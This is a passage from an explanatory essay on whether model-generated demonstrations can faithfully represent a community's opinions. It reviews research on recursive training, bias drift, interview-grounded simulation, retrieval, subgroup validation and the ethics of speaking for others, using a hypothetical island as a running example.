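This fits the mathematics described earlier, since only preference training pushes a tendency beyond its share of the examples. When each round starts from the previous round's parameters, its push adds to the earlier ones. A developer who wants several rounds of islander demonstrations would do better to train each student from the same starting model.

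The study is the best evidence against the idea that recursive training always makes biases worse. But a trait such as optimism can appear in every answer, while a minority view appears in only some of them. An average score could stay level for 20 rounds while the least typical answers disappeared.

### Political lean over 20 generations

In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) studied something closer to a group's views, the political lean of tweets by American senators. They first fine-tuned a small base model on 8,000 pieces of human text. The model wrote new posts, which went into a growing pool along with newly sampled human posts. For each of the later generations, 20 in all, they picked a fresh base model at random from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters and fine-tuned it on 4,000 posts from the pool.

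The political test used five sets of human tweets, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were left-wing. Another model rated the political lean of the generated tweets. The bias shrank when the human tweets leaned strongly left or strongly right, grew when they leaned moderately left, and reversed when they leaned moderately right.

A breakdown of the tweets by partisanship helps explain this odd pattern. Neutral tweets became more common and extreme ones on both sides became rarer, while the share of mildly partisan tweets hardly changed. The average can therefore move in either direction, depending on which extreme was more common to begin with.

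A reduction in bias may not help a developer. If a forum's members hold strong opinions, a student that drifts toward neutral ones represents them less well. On the island, the later students might all express mild worry about the harbour, with none expressing fury about the rents or desperation for the jobs.

The share of model-written text also mattered. In one collection of tweets, quality and diversity barely changed when models wrote one-sixteenth of the new posts in each generation. The losses grew as that share rose to a half, then levelled off. Other collections lost less, so the safe proportion depends on the material. Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 further chains on 800 clusters of posts and articles to find out why. Text that was diverse in meaning or rated as high quality generally degraded less, while text with a varied vocabulary generally degraded more.

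In an earlier experiment on political lean, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024, *Bias Amplification*) repeatedly trained GPT-2, a long-obsolete model from 2019, on its own continuations of political news and found that it leaned further right each time. One version of the study reported that preserving or accumulating earlier data curbed both the bias and model collapse. Another reported that the bias kept growing even when these methods reduced collapse, so it is hard to say whether accumulation helps with bias.

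### Gender gaps in biographies and instructions

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) tracked stereotypes about men's and women's jobs over five rounds of training. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly across 28 professions. The model then generated new biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by being given three real ones as examples. The new biographies became the training data for the next round.

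The test gave a model a real person's biography and two professions to choose from, such as nurse and physician. For each profession, Proskurina and colleagues subtracted the model's accuracy for women from its accuracy for men. To combine the 28 differences, d, into one gap, they used

gap = √(Σd² / 28)

Some chains kept training the same model each round. Others restarted from an earlier model each round and passed on only the text. The table gives the gap in percentage points. Round 0 is the model trained once on human biographies.

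| Training | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, continued biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Same model, example biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Restarted model, continued biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Restarted model, example biographies | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |
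| Same model, human biographies only | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |

Model-written biographies clearly widened the gap, since repeated training on human-written ones didn't. But much of the increase came in the first round, and the later rounds do not show the steady growth that "collapse" suggests. In the third chain, the gap was almost the same in round 5 as in round 1.

In the second chain, the gap grew and then shrank almost to its original size. The shrinking probably doesn't mean the model became fairer, because the model had also become worse at recognising professions in general. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, had dropped from 42% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

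The gender gap in recognition changed a lot for individual professions. In the first chain, the model was better at recognising female nurses than male ones, and the gap grew from 9 percentage points to 43. For fashion models, the gap switched from favouring men to favouring women and back again, so some of the change is noise.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round supports this, because the gap widened while MMLU scores in three of the four chains fell by less than a point or stayed level. The later rounds are harder to interpret, since MMLU scores also fell steadily with human data alone. Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, improved, but this is weak evidence against collapse because they measured it on each round's own training text, and model-written text may be easier to predict.

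Bias need not grow without limit. In *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data*, Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues (2025) started with 50 instructions, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, and had Google's Gemma 2 2B write five new ones from each. After two more generations, the last one contained 6,250 instructions. The researchers varied how many of the original instructions involved stereotyped jobs.

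They measured bias by how close an instruction's meaning was to typically male or female examples, and by how often pronouns matched the stereotype for a job.

| Starting bias | Meaning, start | Meaning, third generation | Pronouns, start | Pronouns, third generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.342 |
| Medium | 0.180 | 0.134 | 0.467 | 0.579 |
| High | 0.273 | 0.203 | 0.542 | 0.535 |

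Kattamuri and colleagues conclude that bias settles at a level typical of the model, between 0.11 and 0.13 on the first measure. The low and medium sets fit this conclusion, but the high set was still at 0.203. On the pronoun measure, bias kept rising in the low set and was above its starting level in the medium set. Three generations are too few to show where bias would settle on either measure.

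The design also makes levelling off likely, because the researchers only prompted the model and never retrained it. Each generation of text could drift toward the model's tendencies, but those tendencies stayed fixed. A developer who keeps using one unchanged generator can expect a similar result, with the islanders coming to resemble that generator's usual islander, however good the first examples were.

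### Letting several preferences choose

Developers usually train on only the better answers a model writes. If they select by a single standard, only the answers that score highest on it eventually remain. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* that selecting by several preferences can prevent this, even without new human data.

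In their model, the generator writes many candidate answers. One preference chooses among them with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. Higher-scoring answers are more likely to win but don't always do so, and the next model learns the distribution of winners exactly. If p(x) is the current probability of answer x, and r₁ and r₂ are the scores it gets under the two preferences, the next probability is

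p(x) × [q exp(r₁(x))/Z₁ + (1 − q) exp(r₂(x))/Z₂]

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of exp(r₁) and exp(r₂). The averages protect the minority. When the answers that the second preference likes become rare, Z₂ falls, so each remaining one gets a larger boost whenever that preference makes the choice.

Apply this to the harbour. Opponents of the ships choose 60% of the time and supporters 40%, and each side is w times as likely to pick an answer it agrees with as one it doesn't. If we require the share of no answers to stay the same from one round to the next, the formula reduces to

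share of no = (0.6w − 0.4) / (w − 1)

This holds only when w is above 1.5. At or below that, the no answers take over completely.

| How often people pick their own side's answer from a pair | Long-run share of no |
|---|---|
| 95% (w = 19) | 61% |
| 75% (w = 3) | 70% |
| 67% (w = 2) | 80% |
| 60% (w = 1.5) | 100% |

The real split therefore stays almost unchanged when people disagree strongly, but the majority view takes over when their preferences are mild. If opponents made every choice, even a moderate preference (w = 3) would raise the share of "no" answers from 60% to 98% in three rounds.

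Falahati and colleagues also show that when the two sides are far apart, the result is a weighted Nash bargaining solution, a standard definition of a fair compromise. Each side's benefit is proportional to the share of answers that suit it. If a is the first side's share and q is its weight, the solution maximises a^q × (1 − a)^(1 − q), which is greatest at a = q.

The proof assumes that the preferences stay the same and favour clearly different answers, that the first model already produces both kinds, and that the number of candidates is very large. It also assumes that answers neither preference favours lose ground in every round, which guarantees that they vanish. The view of the resident who would accept the ships but distrusts the pier contract would survive only if some preference rewarded it. Finally, the proof assumes that each model learns the winners' distribution exactly, so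 the bad luck described earlier cannot occur.

Their experiments show how easily one side can dominate. They repeatedly trained an image generator on its own pictures, with two preferences that each favoured a different kind of object. They measured variety by entropy, which would be 2.30 if ten kinds of object were equally common. Entropy was 1.10 when the two preferences had equal influence and 0.79 when the split was 40–60. At 30–70 it was 0.04, about the same as with one preference alone. A 30% minority would be almost invisible in such a system, although under the ideal theory it would keep its 30% share. In a text experiment, GPT-2 kept a wider range of answer lengths when the two preferred lengths were further apart, but the researchers did not test opinions.

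The method still needs a source of preferences. If members of the community choose the answers, their choices add new information about the group, even though a model wrote every word. The choices reflect the model's assumptions about how opponents and supporters differ if GPT-4o chooses on behalf of both.

### Why small communities may suffer first

Jarvis and colleagues argue that model collapse will affect low-resource communities first. These are groups that have little text online, or that lack the money and computing power to collect data and train models. Such a community's language and opinions are already rare in a general training set, and rare material is lost first. The community also has less human text to dilute what models write.

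The cost of human-written data makes this worse. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that paying people fairly for a large model's training text would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. A community that can't afford to pay for human writing may have to publish model-written text to remain visible, and later models then learn about the community partly from that text. Automatic filtering could also remove some of the remaining human-written text. The filter for one widely used dataset removed every page that contained a word from a list of about 400, including pages by groups that had reclaimed an insult.

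Their argument depends on how fast generated text spreads. They concede that if it made up the same proportion of text everywhere, communities with plenty of data might even suffer first. They think it more likely that generated text will grow with a country's population, because it is cheap to produce, while human-written text online will continue to depend on wealth. Poorer communities would then have less text in total, and a higher proportion of it would come from models.

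The direct evidence is thin. Jarvis and colleagues used GPT-2 to measure how predictable sentences in several languages were, then added sentences GPT-2 generated. The languages' distributions of predictability scores moved closer together, and those for Swedish and Polish shifted most. Neither is an obvious example of a neglected language, and GPT-2 was trained mostly on English. Jarvis and colleagues call the result preliminary, and they didn't test whether any community's opinions disappear.

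The earlier example supports a narrower version of the claim, since a 5% view usually disappeared within ten rounds with 50 examples per round, but hardly ever with 500. Schaeffer and colleagues' reassurance depends on plentiful human data, which a group that can supply only a few dozen demonstrations doesn't have. Kovač and colleagues also found that the properties of text from one website rarely affected what happened to text from another, so abundant data about mainlanders may do little to protect the islanders' perspective.

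A loop can also reduce the supply of data, even without any stereotype. Wang, Cai and colleagues, in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, describe a system that serves one group badly, so members of that group use it less. The developer then collects fewer of their questions, and the next model has less to learn from.

### Has anyone tried it with a community's views?

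No published experiment seems to have trained a model on demonstrations of a community's views, used it to write the next set, and repeated this for several rounds while comparing the models' answers with those of real members. The work on senators' tweets comes closest, but its models imitated posts and did not answer questions as a group would.

The closest method that uses questions stops after one round. Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, had Llama 3 8B write about 13,000 questions modelled on the World Values Survey. The model answered each one without a persona and then as a person from each of 18 countries. Xu and colleagues kept the answers that changed when they named the country and trained the same model on the resulting 62,127 demonstrations.

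After training, the model's answers matched the countries' most common survey answers slightly better, with the average score rising from 66.2 to 67.3 on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. A variant that asked the model to compare cultures reached 68.0. Under the basic method, the score rose for Nigeria but fell for Ethiopia. These scores don't measure whether variety within each country shrank, because they use only the most common answer.

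A second round could have a larger effect than the first. Keeping only the answers that change with the country's name selects for whatever the model portrays as distinctive about that country. If the trained model exaggerates those differences, the same filter will select the exaggerations next time. However, Roe and colleagues' results suggest that supervised training on a large set might keep the differences at the same level. The experiment would need few resources, but nobody seems to have reported it.

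There also seems to be no documented case of such a loop in a released product. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), from the company Locai Labs, describes a model trained partly on British cultural answers written by another model, Qwen3 235B. The content came from CultureBank, a collection of social norms and everyday practices that members of each culture had checked. This is again a single round with grounded demonstrations, and it would become a loop only if Jupiter-N's answers were used to train a successor.

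Accidental loops are harder to rule out. Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that models had produced about 30% of the content on the internet by 2025. A new generator trained on web text will probably learn from the words of some invented islanders as well as real ones, and its developer may have no way to tell the two apart.

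## What keeps the examples closer to the people they describe?

Some remedies are easy, such as giving the persona a name instead of an identity label, asking about specific topics, raising the temperature or sending some questions to a model without survey training. These changes don't give the generator any new information about islanders, but fresh human answers in each round do. How closely the examples reflect islanders' views therefore depends heavily on how a developer collects those views and how much of them reaches the examples.

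### Giving people different answers to choose from

Choosing between answers takes less time than writing them, so developers often have a model write the options and people pick the best one. But people can only choose from the options they are given. If the model writes four answers that all oppose cruise ships, an islander who wants the ships has no way to show it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested how often models leave such views out in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel advice, and chose from four answers to each. In most sets, the answers differed on one of two dimensions that account for much of the variation in the World Values Survey. One contrasts traditional and religious values with secular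 ones, and the other economic and physical security with individual autonomy. Each person's choices gave them a score on both dimensions.

Twenty-one models then answered the same requests in their own words, and GPT-4o scored their answers. In English, every model leaned toward secular values and autonomy. Only 41% of people scored at or above the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. Some of the variety among people was probably noise, because each person's two scores came from only about 14 choices, while the models answered every request. But noise can't explain why all the models leaned the same way.

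When four answers were sampled separately from one model, the set included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a security-minded one 30% of the time. These figures rose to 60% and 53% when Zhang and colleagues requested all four answers at once and told the model that the answers should "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because each answer makes another of the same kind less likely.

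To test whether deliberately varied options help models learn, researchers tried to train models toward each of the four values. With ordinary options, the trained models expressed the intended value better than the original model only about half the time, which is no better than chance. With deliberately varied options, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time. One model that wrote varied options was more useful than the 21 models that had written the original answers in the PRISM dataset.

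No people took part in the training experiment. GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in each pair and also judged the students, so a high score means a student learned what GPT-4o labels traditional. Zhang and colleagues used the same judge for every dataset, which keeps the comparison between datasets fair. The result is good evidence that students can't learn a preference that the options never express, but it doesn't show that a student would represent a real traditional community.

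Community Alignment, the dataset built with this method, does contain people's own choices. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, who earned between $28 and $90 an hour. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see how opinion splits as well as which answer was most popular. In 44% of comparisons, people also explained their choice, so a resident could bring up the mayor's cousin even though a model is unlikely to write an option about him.

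### Interviewing members

An interview gives people more room to raise matters that a questionnaire doesn't list. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI voice interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. A model then answered survey questions as each person, with that person's transcript in its prompt. In the study's first version, the model matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*.

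That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how well a much simpler method would do. A revised version from November 2026, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, makes that comparison on 150 questions from the General Social Survey.

| Basis for the predicted answers | Share that match the person's answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% |
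| Interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview agents matched people's answers 69.4% of the time, which is 87% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. Giving everyone the most common answer would reach 75% by the same calculation. Interviews close half the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency, and interviews combined with survey answers close two-thirds of it. Demographic details close about a twentieth.

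The richer prompts also restored some of the lost disagreement. Dispersion retention rose from 0.70 with demographic details to 0.87 with interviews and survey answers. The average correlation between two opinions fell from 0.36 to 0.21, but the agents' opinions were still more strongly correlated than the participants', which averaged 0.12.

Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping by comparing each agent's answers with those of the person it represented and with a prediction from that person's demographics. Agents given only a self-written paragraph agreed with the demographic prediction more often than with the real person, by 15.6 percentage points, while agents given interviews and survey answers agreed with the real person more often, by 3.6 points.

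The evidence on race is less reassuring. Joon Sung Park told Stanford HAI that interviews capture people's idiosyncrasies, so models fall back on generalisations about race less often. But in the revised results, the gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-predicted racial groups was wider with interviews alone (3.6 points) than with demographic details (1.8 points). Every group probably still gained, because overall accuracy rose by nine points.

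Participants received $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. Interviewing 50 islanders at that rate would cost $3,000. Shorter interviews may be enough, since removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%. A developer might therefore learn more by interviewing five times as many residents for a fifth as long each. But a 24-minute interview isn't the same as a random fifth of a two-hour one, because people may take a while to mention what bothers them.

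The study fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on other participants' real answers to the test questions. This was its closest experiment to training a student on examples written by the agents, which it did not do. The fine-tuned model matched 75.2% of answers when it had each person's interview and survey answers, but only 62.2% when it had just demographic details, so training on real answers did not make up for knowing little about the person. A developer would do well to keep each demonstration attached to a detailed account of the islander it is based on, although a student that has to answer simply as "an islander" can't use much of that detail.

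All the interviews were conducted in English with Americans. Richer information did not improve predictions of how people behaved in games with real money, which suggests that an interview reveals more about opinions than conduct. Three of the researchers founded a company that develops simulations of people, after they had collected the data but before they revised the study.

### Retrieving what members have already judged

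Spica, the retrieval system described at the start, puts cases that members have rated into the prompt. Models wrote the answers in these cases, but members of each group rated how appropriate they were from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues use two formulas to measure how far members agree (stability) and how much they care which answer the model gives (contrast):

stability = −(variance of members' ratings of an answer, averaged over the answers)

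contrast = variance of one member's ratings across the answers, averaged over members

A regression sets the weights for stability, contrast and similarity to the user's question so that the retrieved cases predict the group's ratings on new questions as closely as possible.

Suppose 40% of islanders give 5 to an answer in favour of the ships and 60% give it 1. The variance is 16 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 3.84. If 40% give 5 to an answer about Sunday ferries and 60% give it 4, the variance is 0.24. Other things being equal, Spica will favour the ferry case. This suits a student that should follow the island's shared norms, but it steers the prompt away from subjects that islanders disagree about.

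In the final test, 120 new people from the same four groups rated GPT-4o's answers. The table shows the change compared with GPT-4o without examples.

| Group | Cases chosen by topic alone | Spica |
|---|---|---|
| Religious Democrats | +0.11 | +0.10 |
| Non-religious Democrats | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Religious Republicans | −0.07 | +0.09 |
| Non-religious Republicans | −0.11 | +0.05 |

On a five-point scale, choosing cases by topic alone made the answers slightly worse for Republicans, while Spica made them slightly better for everyone. Only Spica's gain over topic-based retrieval for non-religious Republicans was statistically significant, and only barely. With Llama 3 8B, there was almost no benefit.

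At $12 an hour and a median of half an hour each, the 544 rating sessions would have cost about $3,300, roughly the same as the 50 interviews. The design guaranteed each case only two ratings per group, which is very few for judging whether a group agrees. A developer with the same budget might do better to collect more ratings on fewer cases.

A community's written discussions are another source. In *CommunityBench*, Lin and Wei (2026) tested how well models predict which comments thousands of Reddit communities prefer. Prompts with the original conversations worked better than prompts with a model's summary of the community, and summaries worked better than basic facts about the forum. In Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, bullet-point summaries of the interviews were nearly as good as full transcripts (68.7% against 69.4%). A summary may preserve the facts of one person's life better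 than it preserves a community's arguments.

Accuracy also fell for communities with few subscribers. Lin and Wei suggest this could be because models have less information about them. If so, real posts matter most for these small communities, which also have the fewest posts to retrieve.

### Generating with a base model

If post-training narrows a model's answers, a developer could generate the examples with a base model instead. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that base models are better at imitating people because they learned from many different writers. In their account, the probability of a reply is a sum over the writers who might be speaking:

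p(reply | conversation) = Σ p(writer | conversation) × p(reply | writer, conversation)

A language model continues a conversation based on who is likely to be writing it. A few messages from one person can narrow the possibilities to people who write like her, even without a persona prompt. Assistant training works against this by giving the model a single consistent voice.

Kang and colleagues compared seven base models with the assistants or reasoning models that developers made from them. The models had 7 to 24 billion parameters and predicted what a person would write next in five collections of English conversations. A score called MAUVE measured how closely a model's replies, taken together, resembled the human replies. A score of 1 means the two sets are indistinguishable. On three of the collections, the base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97, and the assistants scored substantially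 lower. The base models' replies to the same message also varied more.

One example resembles the caricatures described earlier. In a travel-planning task, models played a traveller with a list of private preferences, including outdoor seating. When asked how they were, the human traveller and the base model said they were fine, but the assistant model asked for outdoor seating. Across the task, assistant models mentioned three to seven times as many preferences per message as people did.

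Base models also have faults. They sometimes wander off the subject or lose track of what the speaker wanted in a long conversation. They can produce harmful text, they reflect whoever writes most online, and they have difficulty leaving out knowledge the person they are imitating wouldn't have.

A tandem model reduces some of these problems. The base model writes several replies, and an assistant model picks one but cannot rewrite it. Kang and colleagues compared the order in which models and people made moves such as asking and informing in task-oriented conversations. Over three turns, the tandem model's difference from people was 0.28, where 0 is identical. The larger base models scored about 0.33, and their assistant or reasoning versions scored between 0.32 and 0.39. The tandem model's replies stayed nearly as varied as the base models'.

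These results are good evidence of how people talk but weak evidence of what a community thinks, because none of the tasks involved writing as a member of a named group. A base model given only the word "islander" may produce the kind of text outsiders write about islands. Real posts or interview extracts from residents would be a better prompt. The assistant could also discard every pro-ship reply because it judges that view out of character for an islander, and the examples would then omit the view even though the base model produced it.

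A tandem model adds little work, since it needs only several drafts and a selection for each example. It is a reasonable way to turn residents' words into varied demonstrations, but it can't replace collecting those words.

### Several perspectives within each group

The method in *Demographic Pluralism* tries to restore disagreement without asking people for their views. For each survey question, a model chooses the relevant attributes from education, religion and ethnicity, then adds age and gender. Software combines these into groups, such as religious women over 60, and estimates each group's size by multiplying the population shares of its attributes. A model then removes implausible combinations.

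For each remaining group, a model writes a typical persona and several perspectives such a person might have. Each perspective leads to a predicted split of answers. The method averages the splits within each group, then combines the groups.

The main score is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares the predicted split p and the real split q with their average, m:

distance = √[½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)]

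A distance of 0 is a perfect match. The method's distances were 8.4% to 26.4% lower than those of an earlier approach that fine-tunes models on text from different communities. The comparison covered 28,763 combinations of country and question, and a smaller set about health and the environment.

Giving every group the same weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by population, even though larger groups should count for more in a national total. The paper attributes this to larger errors in the groups with more weight. The population weights are also rough because they rely on the assumption that attributes are independent, which also produced unrealistic occupations in the Korean personas.

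To check the groups themselves, the researchers used survey records to calculate the real answers for 79% of them. The average distance from the real answers was 0.381 with one perspective per group and 0.267 with several. The remaining error is still large, since the distance between a 60–40 split and a 90–10 split is about 0.25 with natural logarithms and 0.30 with base 2. Some of the error may come from the survey, because narrow groups can contain few respondents.

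This improvement is real, but it doesn't prove that the perspectives are true to the people they describe. Suppose a model predicts that 95% of older fishermen oppose the ships when it uses one perspective. With four perspectives, it predicts 95%, 90%, 40% and 35%, which average 65%. If the true figure is 60%, the error has fallen from 35 points to 5, even if all four perspectives repeat clichés about fishermen. Averaging almost any set of differing views would correct an overconfident model in this way.

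Two further tests help separate these explanations. Removing the demographic groups but keeping several viewpoints usually made predictions worse, so the groups contributed more than variety. But when a larger model wrote the perspectives, they varied more and the predictions became less accurate, with the distance rising from 0.268 to 0.279 on the full set of questions and from 0.255 to 0.310 on health and the environment. More varied perspectives are therefore not necessarily closer to the variety among people.

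The method seems to recover some real differences in survey answers, but it may add more detailed stereotypes when a model turns the perspectives into prose. The researchers warn that it may reproduce stereotypes and that the filter for implausible groups could remove real minorities. A useful next test would compare the size and direction of each predicted gap, such as the one between younger and older islanders, with the real gap. For now, a developer could use the method to decide which viewpoints to ask islanders about, but shouldn't treat its output as their answers.

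### Checking the examples on the island

Any of these remedies can fail for a particular group, so the developer needs to check the result. Suppose 150 islanders answer 30 questions. The developer uses the answers of 50 islanders to write demonstrations and sets aside the answers of the other 100. The developer also keeps ten questions out of the training set to test whether the student can answer new ones.

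The hidden questions must differ from the training material in substance as well as wording. If the training set includes a question about cruise ships at the pier, a hidden question about cruise ships in the harbour tests little. Park and colleagues used a model and then human reviewers to check 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions, and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to the interview questions.

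Comparing generated answers with real ones, overall and by subgroup, can help keep the examples closer to the people they describe. The table compares the 100 residents' answers to the harbour question with 100 generated demonstrations for the same mix of ages.

| Age | Islanders who say no | Demonstrations that say no |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 3 of 30 (10%) |
| 40 and over | 44 of 70 (63%) | 60 of 70 (86%) |
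| All | 60 of 100 (60%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |

The totals look very close. Both sets have the same most common answer, dispersion retention is 0.99, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.03. A sample of 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Within the subgroups, however, the demonstrations are 43 points too low for younger islanders and 23 points too high for older ones, well outside the margins of about 18 and 11 points. The demonstrations reflect an assumption that young people want the ships and old people don't, and the two errors nearly cancel out when the groups are combined.

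With only 30 younger residents, the developer could easily miss an error of 10 points. Detecting an error that size would take about 100 people in each subgroup, which a small island may not have. Looking for the same error across many questions helps, and so does reporting the uncertainty instead of declaring that a subgroup has passed.

Good evidence supports checking a model against both a community's most common answer and its whole distribution of answers. In Lin and Wei's test of 17 models, DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the communities' estimated distributions but named the most popular of about four options 9.6% of the time. Grok-4's distributions were almost as close, and it named the most popular option 34.5% of the time. The case for checking subgroups is also strong, since Czolgowski and Iyasele found that training a model to represent some groups changed which other groups it represented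 worst.

**The generator should not write the test.** The island's questions could come from past council consultations or from residents, but the answer key should come only from residents. If a model has to score written answers, it should not be the one that wrote the demonstrations. Otherwise, as in He and colleagues' Reddit study, the test can't separate the community's views from the generator's version of them. No study here measures how much a test written by the generator inflates a student's score, but the risk is clear enough to justify a separate test.

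**Members of the group can judge the text.** Residents can notice that every refusal mentions the ancestors, which counting answers can't reveal. But if they judge one answer at a time, Kang and colleagues warn, a generator that always gives the most typical answer may seem more human than people do, because real people sometimes write odd things. They discuss a study in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70% of the time. The figure would be near 50% if the judges couldn't tell the difference, so they had detected one but mislabeled it.

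The developer could instead show residents two sets of ten answers, one real and one generated, and ask which set their neighbours wrote. In 100 independent comparisons, between 40 and 60 correct choices is consistent with guessing, and a result well outside that range in either direction is a warning. The developer should also ask residents what is missing, since they might mention the mayor's cousin, whom the survey would never have revealed.

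The evidence for this step is weaker. Chen and colleagues had group members judge single answers and found differences between methods that were not visible in the overall average. But in Liu and colleagues' study of cultural conversations, people sometimes judged the same conversation in opposite ways, so two or three judges are too few. Judging whole sets follows from Kang and colleagues' argument, but they did not test it with community members.

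After training, the developer should repeat the comparisons on the student's answers, including those to the ten hidden questions. Ziaei's experiments showed that a student can lose variety even when its training data are real survey answers. No published study seems to have tried the whole procedure on one community, so nobody knows how often examples that pass every check still produce a student that the community's members would reject.

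## May a model speak for a group at all?

Suppose the island's demonstrations pass every check. They split 60–40, they mention the pier contract, and residents can't tell them from their neighbours' answers. A resident could still object that a company had a machine write "we islanders" without asking any islanders. More accurate examples would not answer this objection, because it is about who gets to speak and who controls what happens to the words.

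### Alcoff's two claims

In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, the philosopher Linda Alcoff (1991) asked whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One of her examples closely resembles a persona prompt. Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote first-person accounts of Native Canadian women's lives, as if she were Native herself. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over", and she agreed. According to Alcoff, they objected that her writings disempowered Native authors, which could be true even if every detail in the books was right.

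Alcoff first claims that a speaker's position affects the meaning and truth of what she says. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Privilege and Speaking for Others* (2014), a set of teaching notes that quotes the essay at length, reconstructs the argument in steps. A sentence's meaning depends partly on who says it and where, as "I am hungry" shows. Its truth depends on its meaning, so the speaker's position can affect whether it is true. Alcoff concludes that we can't judge a claim without also assessing the politics of the situation.

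The steps clearly hold for first-person demonstrations. A resident who tells a council meeting "we don't want the ships" is giving testimony, and her neighbours can question her about it. If a model writes the same sentence, it isn't part of the "we", no matter how many islanders would agree. Alcoff's conclusion about politics is harder to accept as a general claim. "Six in ten residents oppose the ships" is true or false whoever says it, although the speaker's position may affect how people use it.

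Her second claim is that when privileged people speak for less privileged ones, they have often reinforced the group's oppression. Another of her examples is President Bush's speech after Manuel Noriega overturned Panama's elections in 1989. Bush declared that the Panamanian people had spoken and wanted Noriega out, then planned an invasion. He may well have been right about what most Panamanians thought of Noriega, but that doesn't mean they had asked to be invaded. A cruise company could similarly present an accurate student model's answers in place of a public consultation.

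Speaking for a group can harm it even when the speaker means well. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives and carers have often pressed for medical treatment while autistic people's own preference for accommodation and less stigma went unheard.

Alcoff doesn't think speaking *about* a group instead of *for* it solves the problem, since a speaker who describes others also interprets their needs and who they are. Still, a developer has a good reason to prefer the third person. A student model that reports a survey result can name the survey for readers to look up, whereas one that answers "as an islander" claims a resident's authority without giving readers anything to check.

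### The objection applied to models

Agnew and colleagues separate the faults that better models might fix from conflicts that would remain. In discussing the conflicts, they draw on Sherry Arnstein's 1969 essay on public planning, which defined participation as a transfer of power to people who had been excluded from decisions. On this view, participants can withhold data as well as supply it. They can also leave, complain or resist, and someone who sees an unethical project can go to a regulator or a newspaper. A generator will do none of this on the islanders' behalf, so replacing them with one leaves the developer in sole control.

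How much power participants lose when a model replaces them depends on how much they had. A crowdworker who rates answers for half an hour can leave but usually has no say in the project's purpose, and Ziems and colleagues note that managers and clients often decide which values the labels should reflect. Replacing that worker takes much less influence from a community than replacing residents who help choose the questions. Agnew and colleagues criticize shallow participation. They also accept that a community may want to give up its role, but they think developers should ask it first.

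Agnew and colleagues also argue that a researcher makes sense of an answer by assuming that she could trade places with the person who gave it. They imagine an alien that wanders into a laboratory and nudges a computer mouse, recording a 2 on a seven-point preference scale. The researcher has a data point but no reason to think it expresses a preference. Models are less foreign than the alien because they learned from human writing, but a developer still can't ask a generator what experience lies behind an answer that expresses worry about rents. This matters more when the developer needs to know why islanders hold a view than when the aim is only to match their answers.

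Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, studied synthetic faces for training and testing facial recognition. Their first worry is "diversity-washing", in which synthetic data answers criticism of an unrepresentative dataset only superficially. One of the researchers had used commercial software to generate faces with race set to random. The result was balanced by gender and looked diverse at first, but most of the faces were white, and the software had no options for Asian people, Middle Eastern people or Black women. Microsoft's FaceSynthetics dataset contains 100,000 invented individuals derived from only 511 scans of real people. Thirty of the scans were of Black men, and several other groups had fewer.

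The same thing can happen with text. A developer can announce 10,000 demonstrations from an under-represented island, and the number will look like an achievement even if the developer has never spoken to anyone who lives there.

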